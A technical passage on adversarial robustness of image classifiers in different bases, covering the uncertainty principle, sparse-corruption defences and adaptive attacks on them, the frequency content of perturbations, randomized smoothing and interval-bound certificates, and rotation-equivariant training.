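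That last result is less damning than it sounds, because the budget is so large. If the Fourier coefficients of a gradient behave like random complex numbers, the first-order gain from a Fourier-l_∞ budget is about 0.89 ε√d times the gradient's length. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 20/255, this equals the gain from an l_2 budget of 3.9, nearly eight times the usual 0.5. A network trained for the usual budgets would probably fail against a perturbation this large in almost any basis. The similar scores of the corruption-trained and adversarially trained networks are more interesting, because their scores differ widely under pixel attacks. However, the attack ran for only 20 iterations without restarts, so the true radii may be smaller and may differ more.

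### The uncertainty principle

The table above shows the two-layer network losing pixel l_∞ robustness as it gains Fourier-l_∞ robustness. Behind this is the uncertainty principle, which rules out vectors that are sparse both in pixels and in Fourier coefficients. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, give a short proof. Suppose w has only k nonzero Fourier coefficients. Each pixel entry of w is a sum of these k numbers, each multiplied by a factor of magnitude 1/√d. The magnitudes of the k numbers add up to at most √k‖w‖₂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so

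$$|w_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\;\|w\|_2\quad\text{for every pixel } i.$$

If no entry of w can be large, at least d/k entries must be nonzero, because the squares of fewer entries could not sum to the squared length of w.

The squared length of w is at most its largest entry times its l_1 norm. Since a w with k frequencies has no entry larger than √(k/d)‖w‖₂, ‖w‖₁ is at least √(d/k)‖w‖₂. A linear classifier that uses k frequencies therefore has a pixel l_∞ radius of at most √(k/d) times its l_2 radius. With 1,024 pixels and 16 frequencies, the l_∞ radius is at most an eighth of the l_2 radius.

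The loss can be large. For example, a training set could consist of an input with 1,024 entries, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.1, and its negative, which has the opposite label. The constant pattern has by far the largest Fourier coefficient, 3.23, so the two-layer convolutional network learns to add up all the entries. Its Fourier-l_∞ radius is 3.23 and its pixel l_∞ radius is 0.10. A classifier that uses only the entry equal to 1 has a pixel l_∞ radius of 1, ten times as large, but a Fourier-l_∞ radius of only 0.03.

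A classifier that is robust to Fourier-l_∞ perturbations is also robust to sparse pixel changes. Changing one pixel by a changes every Fourier coefficient by only a/√d. A perturbation with pixel l_1 norm s therefore has no Fourier coefficient larger than s/√d, so a classifier with Fourier-l_∞ radius r has a pixel l_1 radius of at least r√d.

### A defence built on sparsity in two bases

Bafna and colleagues proved the principle in order to defend against attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount, as a sticker on a road sign does. Photographs are approximately sparse in the DCT basis and such an attack is sparse in pixels, so an algorithm might separate the two. Theirs starts with empty estimates of both the image and the corruption, then repeats two operations:

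- subtract the estimated corruption from the received picture, transform to DCT coefficients, and keep the k largest as the new image estimate;
- subtract the estimated image from the received picture, and keep the t largest pixel values as the new corruption estimate.

The recovered image then goes to a classifier trained on images compressed to k coefficients. Just compressing the attacked image would not be enough, because one extreme pixel would change all the coefficients.

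The accompanying theorem bounds the distance between the recovered coefficients and the true ones when t is at most a small multiple of n/k, where n is the number of pixels. No such theorem is possible for l_∞ attacks, because an attacker who may change every pixel slightly can add a faint cosine pattern. This pattern is also sparse in the DCT basis, so no algorithm could tell it apart from the image.

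The first results looked good, with the correction restoring most of the lost accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, an attack on 30 pixels lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the correction restored it to 83.1%. A stronger attack, with no preset number of pixels, lowered accuracy to zero, and the correction restored it to 85.7%. On MNIST, the correction raised accuracy after the stronger attack from zero to only 72.8%, compared with 99.0% on unaltered digits.

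The theorem does not explain these numbers. For MNIST, with n = 784 and k = 40, the constants used in the proof give no guarantee for even one corrupted pixel. Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns the distance between images, and a classifier can still misclassify an image close to the original.

The attacks in those experiments also did not account for the correction step. Bafna and colleagues had described their defence as non-differentiable, which would have made it hard to attack by following gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found that every step could be differentiated, and applied an existing few-pixel attack to the correction and classifier together. On MNIST, the attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defence. The original claim of more than 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels was also implausible,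 because changing 25 pixels can change which digit a person sees.

This breaks the defence, although the mathematics of separating two sparse signals still holds. Bafna and colleagues had suggested starting the algorithm from random values to prevent reverse engineering, but neither their experiments nor the later attack tested that version.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

The theorem on convolutional networks does not favour high frequencies over low ones, because the l_1 norm weights all coefficients equally. Yet many researchers have described adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise, and several proposed defences use JPEG compression or blurring to remove it.

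*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) measured the average Fourier spectrum of successful PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. Against an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies, so they were high-frequency only relative to natural images, which are concentrated in low frequencies. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, as natural images are.

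They also added single Fourier patterns of fixed length to test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker could therefore still use many other frequencies if the high ones were removed, which explains why JPEG compression fails as a defence.

A flat average spectrum doesn't show whether individual perturbations are sparse. If each perturbation used only a few frequencies, and those frequencies differed from image to image, the average would still look flat. This matters because the effect of a Fourier budget depends on the sparsity of each image's gradient. The spectrum also depends on the attack, since the sign step of a pixel l_∞ attack itself adds high frequencies.

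Maiya and colleagues found that frequency-restricted attacks worked differently on different data sets, and they argue that the data set determines which frequencies a network is most sensitive to. Consistent with this view, the gradients of ordinary networks were strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet. The pattern held for a second architecture, for resized images and for l_2 attacks. The researchers also trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest frequency band deleted. This lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 35 on ImageNet, which suggests that CIFAR-10 networks can classify images unusually well from high frequencies.

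Maiya and colleagues dispute a finding of Yin and colleagues on low-frequency training, but the two results are compatible. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. Its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, though it became more robust to individual low-frequency patterns. Maiya and colleagues' networks that resisted low-frequency attacks had trained on worst-case perturbations instead. The fog experiment shows that fog differs from random noise with the same spectrum, but it gives no reason to think that low-frequency adversarial training fails.

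Caro and colleagues found that architectures trained on the same images differ in the frequencies of their adversarial perturbations, so the data set is only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), convolutional networks with short filters had higher-frequency perturbations than those with full-width filters. Networks with equally short filters but separate weights at each position also differed markedly from the short-filter convolutional networks, so weight sharing matters as well as filter size. On ImageNet, purely convolutional networks had higher-frequency perturbations than vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

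In another experiment, the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images contained an added signal that revealed the correct class. With this signal, the accuracy of a deeper linear network with short filters rose from 42.5% to 98.5%, while that of the comparable network with full-width filters rose only from 40.1% to 41.0%.

Caro and colleagues explain the effect of filter size with the uncertainty principle, under which a filter that covers few pixels cannot be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. This convincingly explains why short filters let in some high frequencies. It explains less well why they would favour high frequencies, because a filter that averages neighbouring pixels is short and still passes mostly low frequencies. The preference probably also depends on high-frequency information in the training images. The pattern did not hold on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have less of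 this information.

Newer measurements also point to a mixture of causes. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from adversarial images, then gradually restored them. For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the higher frequencies returned, so the middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage. For vision transformers, the low and middle frequencies were already harmful. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that perturbations against an ordinary ImageNet network contained less high-frequency content than those against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet network was a vision transformer, so architecture may account for part of the difference.

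Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out the middle and high frequencies to protect convolutional networks. Their accuracy under attack peaked at 40%, far below normal accuracy, and the attacks did not account for the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can search among the frequencies it keeps. Faghri and colleagues ran this kind of low-frequency Fourier attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no filter. It succeeded, but needed a bound of about 45/255 to 50/255 per coefficient, compared with 8/255 to 15/255 for high-frequency attacks. Those bounds are not directly comparable, because at the same ε the largest allowed perturbation is shorter in a band with fewer coefficients.

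## Certificates: which guarantees hold in every basis

Certificates do not depend on which attacks an experimenter tried, unlike the results for frequency filters. Some certificates hold in every orthonormal basis, but others hold only in the coordinates the verifier uses and can guarantee almost nothing after a rotation.

### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, the base classifier, into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to x many times and returns the class that f chooses most often:

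$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is Gaussian, independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an attacker can move x without changing g's answer. If f returns the most likely class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with l_2 norm below

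$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.16) is about −1, so with σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 84% and 16%, R is about 0.5.

For two classes, the proof asks which base classifier with the given p_A would suffer most when the attacker shifts the image by δ. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Only the noise along δ then matters, and the probability of the original class falls to

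$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula does not depend on the direction of δ because this kind of noise has no preferred axes. Smoothing the same classifier in DCT coefficients means adding the noise η to Qx and converting back to pixels before applying f. The noise that reaches f is then Qᵀη, which has the same distribution as η, so p_A, p_B and R are unchanged. Clipping the noisy pixels to their valid range does not affect this result, because the theorem holds for any f, including one that clips its input first.

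Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the best possible. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed version changes its prediction when δ is added to the input. The largest region that can be certified from the probabilities alone is therefore an l_2 ball.

In practice one estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an l_2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

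Other noise can make a certificate depend on the choice of axes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that asymmetric noise certifies regions that extend further in some directions than in others. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found that uniform noise in a cube works best against l_1 perturbations. On CIFAR-10 it certified 18% of images at an l_1 radius of 4, compared with 3% for Laplace noise. But that radius is measured in the pixel basis. Changing the flat-pattern coefficient of one colour channel by c changes each of 1,024 pixels by c/32, for a total l_1 change of 32c. A pixel l_1 certificate of radius 4 therefore covers a change of only 0.125 in that coefficient.

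### Every rotated cube fits inside the ball

An l_2 certificate of radius R gives an l_∞ certificate of radius R/√d in every orthonormal basis, because the l_2 ball of radius R contains every rotated cube of half-width R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, an l_2 radius of 0.5 gives an l_∞ radius of 0.0090, or 2.3/255. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, which has 150,528 coordinates, the same l_2 radius gives 0.33/255.

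The converse also holds. Any vector of length R is a corner of some rotated cube with half-width R/√d, so these cubes together fill the l_2 ball of radius R. Certifying an l_∞ radius of R/√d in every basis is therefore the same as certifying an l_2 radius of R. The conversion loses nothing when the guarantee must hold in every basis, but if only one basis matters, R/√d can be much smaller than the l_∞ radius that could be certified there.

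How far the certified radius falls below the true radius depends on the classifier. For the four-dimensional classifiers A and B, the certified l_∞ radii are 0.15 and 0.2. A's certified radius equals its true radius in the Hadamard basis, and B's equals its true radius in the original basis. In the other basis, each classifier's true radius is twice its certified radius.

In high dimensions the loss is usually smaller. For CIFAR-10 images, a linear classifier's l_∞ radius in a random basis is about 1/44 of its l_2 radius, so dividing the l_2 radius by 55.4 underestimates the l_∞ radius by about 20%. By the same first-order estimate, the frog-and-ship networks whose gradients Lunk and colleagues measured would lose 12% to 22% in the pixel basis. If smoothed networks have similar gradients, requiring a guarantee in every basis explains only a small part of why their pixel l_∞ certificates are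 weak. It would explain much more in a basis where the gradients are sparse.

### Projecting the image first

Knowing that the classifier ignores part of its input allows a smaller divisor than √d. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, use classifiers of the form f(Πx), where Π projects the image onto an r-dimensional subspace. (Awasthi also led the experiments on training against DCT attacks, with different co-authors.) Such a classifier responds to a perturbation δ only through Πδ, so what matters is how long Πδ can be. For an l_∞ budget of 1, the answer is the ∞→2 operator norm,

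$$\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}=\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le1}\|\Pi v\|_2 .$$

If δ changes the decision, so does Πδ, because projecting a second time does nothing. With an l_2 certificate of radius R, Πδ must then be at least R long, which requires

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \ge\ \frac{R}{\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}} .$$

The right-hand side is the certified l_∞ radius in the basis used to write Π and v.

The norm lies between √r and √d. Averaged over all vectors v with entries of 1 and −1, the squared length of Πv is exactly r, so Πv has length at least √r for some v. Every such v has length √d, and a projection cannot lengthen it, so the norm is at most √d. The norm equals √r when r coordinate axes span the subspace, and √d when the subspace contains a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1. By duality, the norm is also the largest l_1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace. For the one-dimensional subspace of flat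 images, it is √d in the pixel basis and 1 in the DCT basis.

Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, and a certificate needs an upper bound, so searching for a bad v is not enough. Awasthi and colleagues start from the fact that the squared norm is the maximum of vᵀΠv over the cube. Suppose one finds nonnegative numbers y₁, …, y_d such that the matrix diag(y) − Π has no negative eigenvalue. Then

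$$v^{\mathsf T}\Pi v\;\le\;\sum_i y_i v_i^2\;\le\;\sum_i y_i ,$$

and the numbers y are a short proof of the bound that anyone can check. Finding the best y is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimization problem, and its solution overestimates the norm by at most 25%. A multiplicative-weights algorithm solves it approximately, in about 9 minutes for random matrices with 4,500 rows, compared with 93 minutes for a commercial solver.

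For CIFAR-10, the subspace is spanned by 200 directions per colour channel, chosen to capture most of the images' variation and to be sparse in the DCT basis. The bound on the norm is 30.22, compared with 55.42 for √d, so an l_2 radius of 0.5 certifies a DCT l_∞ radius of 0.0165 instead of 0.0090. No subspace of dimension 600 can have a norm below √600, or about 24.5, so there is little left to gain at this dimension. Speech recordings gave similar results. For frames of 1,200 numbers and subspaces of dimension 200, the bounds were between 21.3 and 24.4, compared with 34.6 for √d.

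The improvement is specific to the DCT basis. A subspace that captures most of the variation in photographs almost certainly contains uniformly or nearly uniformly bright images. If an attacker brightens every pixel by ε, the projection therefore removes almost none of the change, and its norm in the pixel basis is close to 55.4. In a random basis the norm would be at least about 44, the typical l_1 norm of a single unit vector. Awasthi and colleagues found higher certified accuracy in the DCT basis than for a smoothed network without a projection, whose l_2 radii they divided by 55.42 to get l_∞ radii. That comparison is fair for DCT perturbations, but the unprojected network's smaller radii hold in every basis.

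Projection can also improve the l_2 certificate. Noise of standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d, but only about σ√r of it survives the projection, so the classifier can tolerate a larger σ. One CIFAR-10 network with a projection certified at least 35% of images at an l_2 radius of 1 and classified about 65% of unaltered images correctly. Without the projection, a network with the same certified accuracy classified about 50% of unaltered images correctly. At very small radii, the network without a projection did better because the projection discards some useful detail.

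### Interval bounds and rotations

Interval bound propagation depends on the coordinate basis. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes how the verifier starts with an interval x_i ± ε for every pixel and computes, layer by layer, an interval containing all possible values of each unit. If the input intervals of a linear layer with weights W have half-widths h, the output intervals have half-widths |W|h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The verifier certifies the image if the lower bound on the true class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score.

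These intervals are always valid, but they don't account for how units vary together. Suppose two pixels can each change by up to ε, and a first layer computes their scaled sum and difference, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Each result has a half-width of √2 ε. If a second layer undoes the rotation, its outputs are the original pixels, which can change by up to ε. The verifier computes half-widths of 2ε for them because its calculation allows the sum and the difference to reach their extreme values at once, which no perturbation in the budget can achieve. With 1,024 pixels and the Hadamard transform, the same two steps make the intervals 1,024 times too wide.

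To certify a network that takes pixels as input against a bound on the coordinates z = Qx, one can add a first layer that computes Qᵀz and give the verifier the intervals z_i ± ε. The results below are for classifiers A and B, with the Hadamard matrix as Q.

| Classifier | True l_∞ radius, old and Hadamard basis | Interval certificate, old and Hadamard basis | l_2 radius divided by √d, every basis |
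|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 and 0.15 | 0.3 and 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.2 |

The interval certificate is exact in the old basis. In the Hadamard basis, it certifies a quarter of B's true radius, while the every-basis certificate certifies half.

Multiplying the two linear layers into a single matrix would fix this example. In a deep network, doing so makes the intervals exact only for the first layer, where a unit with weights w has a half-width of ε‖Qw‖₁. The interval calculation for later layers still ignores the dependence between units. Training with interval bounds on pixels favours small ‖w‖₁, which does not keep ‖Qw‖₁ small.

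The guarantee for networks built from l_∞ distances depends just as much on the basis. Each unit outputs the l_∞ distance between its input vector and a learned vector, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, if no input coordinate changes by more than ε, no output does either, through any number of layers. The decision therefore cannot change as long as ε is less than half the gap between the two highest scores. A rotation placed before the network can turn a change of ε in every coordinate into a change of ε√d in one coordinate, which shrinks the guaranteed radius by a factor of √d.

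For CIFAR-10 images, the following l_∞ radii follow from each kind of certificate alone. The true radii may be larger.

| Certificate | Pixel basis | DCT basis | Every basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 radius of 0.5 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| l_2 radius of 0.5 with the DCT projection | 0.0090 | 0.0165 | 0.0090 |
| Pixel l_∞ radius of 8/255 | 0.0314 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |

### Limits on smoothing for l_∞ budgets

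Gaussian noise gives weak l_∞ certificates, and three papers from 2020 show that no other noise distribution can do much better in high dimensions.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a base classifier that compares the sum of all coordinates with a threshold. Independent noise of standard deviation σ typically moves this sum by only σ√d, because much of it cancels. An attacker who adds ε to every coordinate moves the sum by εd, and so can overcome the noise once ε is a modest multiple of σ/√d. For any symmetric noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with a continuous distribution, the largest l_∞ radius that one can certify for all base classifiers with the given probabilities is at most

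$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and class probabilities of 84% and 16%, this upper bound on the certified l_∞ radius is 0.016. Gaussian noise certifies 0.0090, so no other noise of this type and strength could double its radius. Kumar and colleagues prove that uniform noise in a cube, the shape of an l_∞ ball, certifies a radius below 2√3σ/d, which is 0.0006 here.

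*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) also covers noise that is correlated between pixels. If the noise protects every base classifier against l_∞ changes of size ε, its distribution must barely change when it is shifted to any corner of the cube of allowed changes. At least d/2 of these shifts can be at right angles to one another, each at least ε√(d/2) long, and the noise has to be spread out along all of them. Its standard deviation must therefore grow like ε√d in 99% of the pixels, so the noise hides the image once d is large enough.

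The constants in the proof are loose, so the theorem becomes restrictive only at high dimension. For a radius of 8/255 and a gap of 0.5 between the top two probabilities, it requires a root-mean-square noise of only 0.087 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet the figure is 0.61, which would ruin most pictures if neighbouring pixels carried independent information. Because their information overlaps, larger images can tolerate more noise. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 48 and 64, and found similar certified accuracy at the same l_∞ radius when the noise grew in proportion to √d. They present this as support for the scaling law. It also shows that the extra noise need not reduce accuracy when the extra pixels are redundant.

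Yang and colleagues prove the most general result, since they allow the noise to vary with the input. They assume only that some base classifier can still distinguish distant images after smoothing, and that the certificate uses only the base classifier's class probabilities. The certified l_∞ radius is then at most a constant divided by √d, and Gaussian noise achieves this limit up to a constant factor. The proof uses the norm's cotype, a geometric property that rotation does not change, so the same limit applies to an l_∞ bound on DCT coefficients. Designing the noise for a single basis increases the radius by at most a constant factor, because the certificate must still cover base classifiers that are dense in that basis.

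None of the three theorems applies to interval bounds, which use the network's weights. The theorems also don't rule out smoothing methods that use more information about the base classifier. The DCT projection is an example, since its certificate uses information about which directions the classifier ignores. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension to get around their result. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier method that measures many more statistics of the base classifier but is about 100 times slower.

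Certificates can also use the gradient G of the smoothed function. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use it to tighten the l_2 certificate for smoothed networks that predict a number, such as the angle of a rotated digit. Their bound depends only on the length of G, so it is the same in every basis. Their derivation suggests an l_∞ version in which the first-order term would be ε‖QG‖₁ instead of ε√d‖G‖₂. This certificate could be tighter in a basis where G is sparse, but estimating the full gradient, rather than just its length, takes far too many samples.

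### l_∞ certification in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, a certificate that holds in every orthonormal basis was competitive even in the pixel basis. Blum and colleagues used smoothing to obtain a probabilistic l_2 guarantee, then divided its radius by √d. This certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l_∞ radius of 2/255, compared with 50.0% for an earlier network trained with interval bounds.

Methods that depend on the pixel axes have since improved by combining adversarial training with training on interval bounds. Adversarial training uses attacks, which give a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while interval bounds give an upper bound. Training on the upper bound alone makes a network easy to verify but less accurate. Surprisingly, upper bounds tighter than interval bounds tend to produce worse networks, apparently because they are harder to optimise. Melis and colleagues also train the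 new network to reproduce, on attacked images, the outputs that an adversarially trained teacher network gives on the unaltered images. They report the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Like most work on certified training, theirs considers only l_∞ bounds on the input coordinates, here the pixels.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius of 8/255. These methods limit how fast a network's scores can change with its input, and they include networks built from l_∞ distances.

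Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant in the l_2 norm gives certificates that hold in every orthonormal basis, without the sampling that smoothing requires. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends such networks to billions of parameters and improves on earlier ones at every radius tested except 108/255 on CIFAR-10, where an older network has the highest certified accuracy, 49.0%. Dividing that radius by √d gives an l_∞ radius of 1.95/255 in every orthonormal basis. Smoothing is still used for small l_∞ radii, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) runs it on a Raspberry Pi 4.

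## Retraining on rotated data: which learning algorithms notice

Attacks and certificates are applied to a classifier that is already trained. Rotating all the images before training may lead the learning algorithm to return a different classifier, which can change even the l_2 scores. Some algorithms provably return the same classifier in the new coordinates, but several common ones do not.

### What it means not to notice

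A learning algorithm 𝒜 takes training inputs x_i with labels y_i and returns a classifier. It is a rotation-equivariant learner if, for every orthonormal matrix Q and every input x,

$$\mathcal A\big(\{(Qx_i,y_i)\}\big)(Qx)=\mathcal A\big(\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)(x).$$

The classifier trained on rotated images then gives a rotated test image the same label that the original classifier gives the original image. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) state this definition for any group of transformations in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, building on a 2004 paper by Andrew Ng that called the property orthogonal invariance.

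Training usually involves randomness, for instance in the initial weights, so the two sides only need to have the same probability distribution. They must have the same distribution as whole functions, not just separately at each x, because a robust radius depends on the classifier's outputs at many points around the input.

### The proof for gradient descent

The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies the input x by a matrix W, and the later layers depend on x only through Wx. Suppose two training runs are identical except that one starts from W and uses the inputs x_i, while the other starts from WQᵀ and uses the rotated inputs Qx_i. Since WQᵀQx_i = Wx_i, both networks initially compute the same hidden values, outputs and loss, so the gradients for all later layers are also the same.

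For the first layer, let u_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to Wx_i, which is also the same for both trainers. The two first-layer gradients are

$$G=\sum_i u_i x_i^{\mathsf T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i u_i (Qx_i)^{\mathsf T}=GQ^{\mathsf T}.$$

After a step of size η, the first trainer's weight matrix is W − ηG and the second's is (W − ηG)Qᵀ. The second matrix is still the first multiplied by Qᵀ, so the same argument applies at every later step. At the end of training, the second network gives the same output for Qx as the first gives for x.

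In practice, the second trainer would draw new initial weights instead of using WQᵀ. If the entries of W are independent Gaussians with equal variance, WQᵀ has the same distribution as W, so drawing new weights makes no difference on average over training runs.

The argument works for any depth, width and activation function. Li and colleagues extend it to random batches of examples, momentum and l_2 penalties on the weights. If the first layer starts at zero, Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, is equivariant under every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch the data.

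For an equivariant learner, l_2 robust accuracy stays the same after retraining on rotated data, apart from the usual variation between runs. The l_∞ score changes exactly as it would if we kept the old network and moved only the budget to basis Q, so the √d limits and the estimates for random rotations also apply to the retrained network.

Ordinary training code often breaks the conditions of the proof in small ways. Many libraries draw initial weights from a uniform distribution, which has preferred axes. Dividing each pixel by its standard deviation, or adding mirrored and cropped copies of the images, also depends on the pixel basis. Clipping perturbed pixels to their valid range breaks the equivariance of adversarial training with an l_2 budget.

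### Learners tied to the axes

Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. After a rotation, the largest entry of Qg generally corresponds to a direction that was not a coordinate axis before. Sign gradient descent moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, and sgn(Qg) is generally not Q sgn(g). The widely used optimiser Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. Its first step is almost exactly a sign step, so it depends on the axes too. Li and colleagues list Adam, the related method AdaGrad and l_p penalties as equivariant only under permutations and sign flips, the same changes of basis that preserve every l_p norm.

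The form of the classifier can have the same effect. After a rotation that mixes all pixels, a convolutional network generally has no filters that compute its old function from the new coordinates, so the proof fails at its first step. Linear convolutional networks with full-width filters can compute any linear function in any basis, but gradient descent biases them towards functions with few Fourier frequencies. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees turns a boundary that took a single split into a diagonal, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase.

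Adversarial training with an l_∞ budget ε makes even plain gradient descent depend on the choice of axes, because the worst-case loss of a linear classifier depends on the l_1 norm of its weights. For an exponential loss and no constant term, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps converges in direction to the shortest w that classifies every perturbed training input correctly, if such a w exists. They also rewrite the result as minimising ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ on the unperturbed inputs, where λ grows with ε and only the second term depends on the basis.

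The four-dimensional training set used earlier, x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and its negative, illustrates this. In Hadamard coordinates, x is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0). Suppose a linear classifier has no constant term and its weights w start at zero. The loss always falls fastest when w moves along x, so gradient descent ends with weights proportional to x. In the original coordinates, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, which gives classifier A, and sign gradient descent increases all four weights equally, which gives classifier B. In Hadamard coordinates, coordinate descent gives B, and sign gradient descent gives equal weight to the three nonzero coordinates.

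| Training method | l_2 radius, trained on the original coordinates | l_2 radius, trained on the Hadamard coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Coordinate descent | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Sign gradient descent | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Gradient descent with l_∞ adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the final weights are proportional to the coordinates of x after each has moved towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. With ε = 0.25, only the largest coordinate stays nonzero, so adversarial training returns A when trained on one description of the data and B when trained on the other.

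### The price of ignoring the axes

Suppose each input has d coordinates, only one of which is nonzero. That coordinate is 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. Li and colleagues point out that once the training set is fixed, a rotation-equivariant learner can use only the inner products between a new input and the training inputs. If the new input's nonzero coordinate never appeared in training, all of these inner products are zero whichever label is correct, so the learner can only guess. After d/2 examples, at least half of the coordinates have not appeared, so the error rate is at least 25%. A convolutional network that adds up all the coordinates and multiplies by one shared weight can learn the task from one example.

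Their main result concerns a harder task, deciding whether the first half of the coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Equivariant learners need a number of examples proportional to d², while for a suitable convolutional network the number does not grow with d. An equivariant learner does equally well on every rotated version of the task, and the rotated versions form a family of quadratic rules with on the order of d² free parameters. Convolutional networks also consistently beat fully connected ones on real images from CIFAR-10, labelled by whether the first colour channel had a larger l_2 norm than the second.

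By the same reasoning, no algorithm can learn all rotated versions of the task from fewer examples than the best equivariant learner needs. A convolutional network must therefore lose its advantage under some rotations. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so retraining on rotated data can lower a robustness score simply because the network has learned less.

### Which attack each optimiser resists

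Faghri and colleagues connect the choice of optimiser to a specific attack norm. Gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign gradient descent are all forms of steepest descent, which chooses each step Δw to minimise

$$\nabla L(w)\cdot\Delta w+\tfrac12\|\Delta w\|^2$$

for some norm. With the l_2 norm the step is the negative gradient. With the l_1 norm it is cheapest to change only the coordinate with the largest gradient, and with the l_∞ norm it is best to change every coordinate by the same amount.

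Gunasekar and colleagues had shown that these methods converge to the largest achievable ratio of the smallest training score to the norm of w, measured in the optimiser's own norm. Their result assumes a linear classifier, separable training data, an exponential loss and small enough steps. Because minimising the dual norm maximises robustness, steepest descent in a given norm therefore converges to a classifier that is maximally robust to attacks bounded in the dual of that norm (Corollary 1). The radii below are for the four-dimensional example in its original coordinates.

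| Optimiser | Norm of its steps | Attack it resists best | l_1, l_2 and l_∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent | l_∞ | l_1 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Gradient descent | l_2 | l_2 | 0.60, 0.42, 0.23 |
| Coordinate descent | l_1 | l_∞ | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |

Training with sign steps protects against l_1 attacks. This pairing is easy to reverse because l_∞ attackers also take sign steps.

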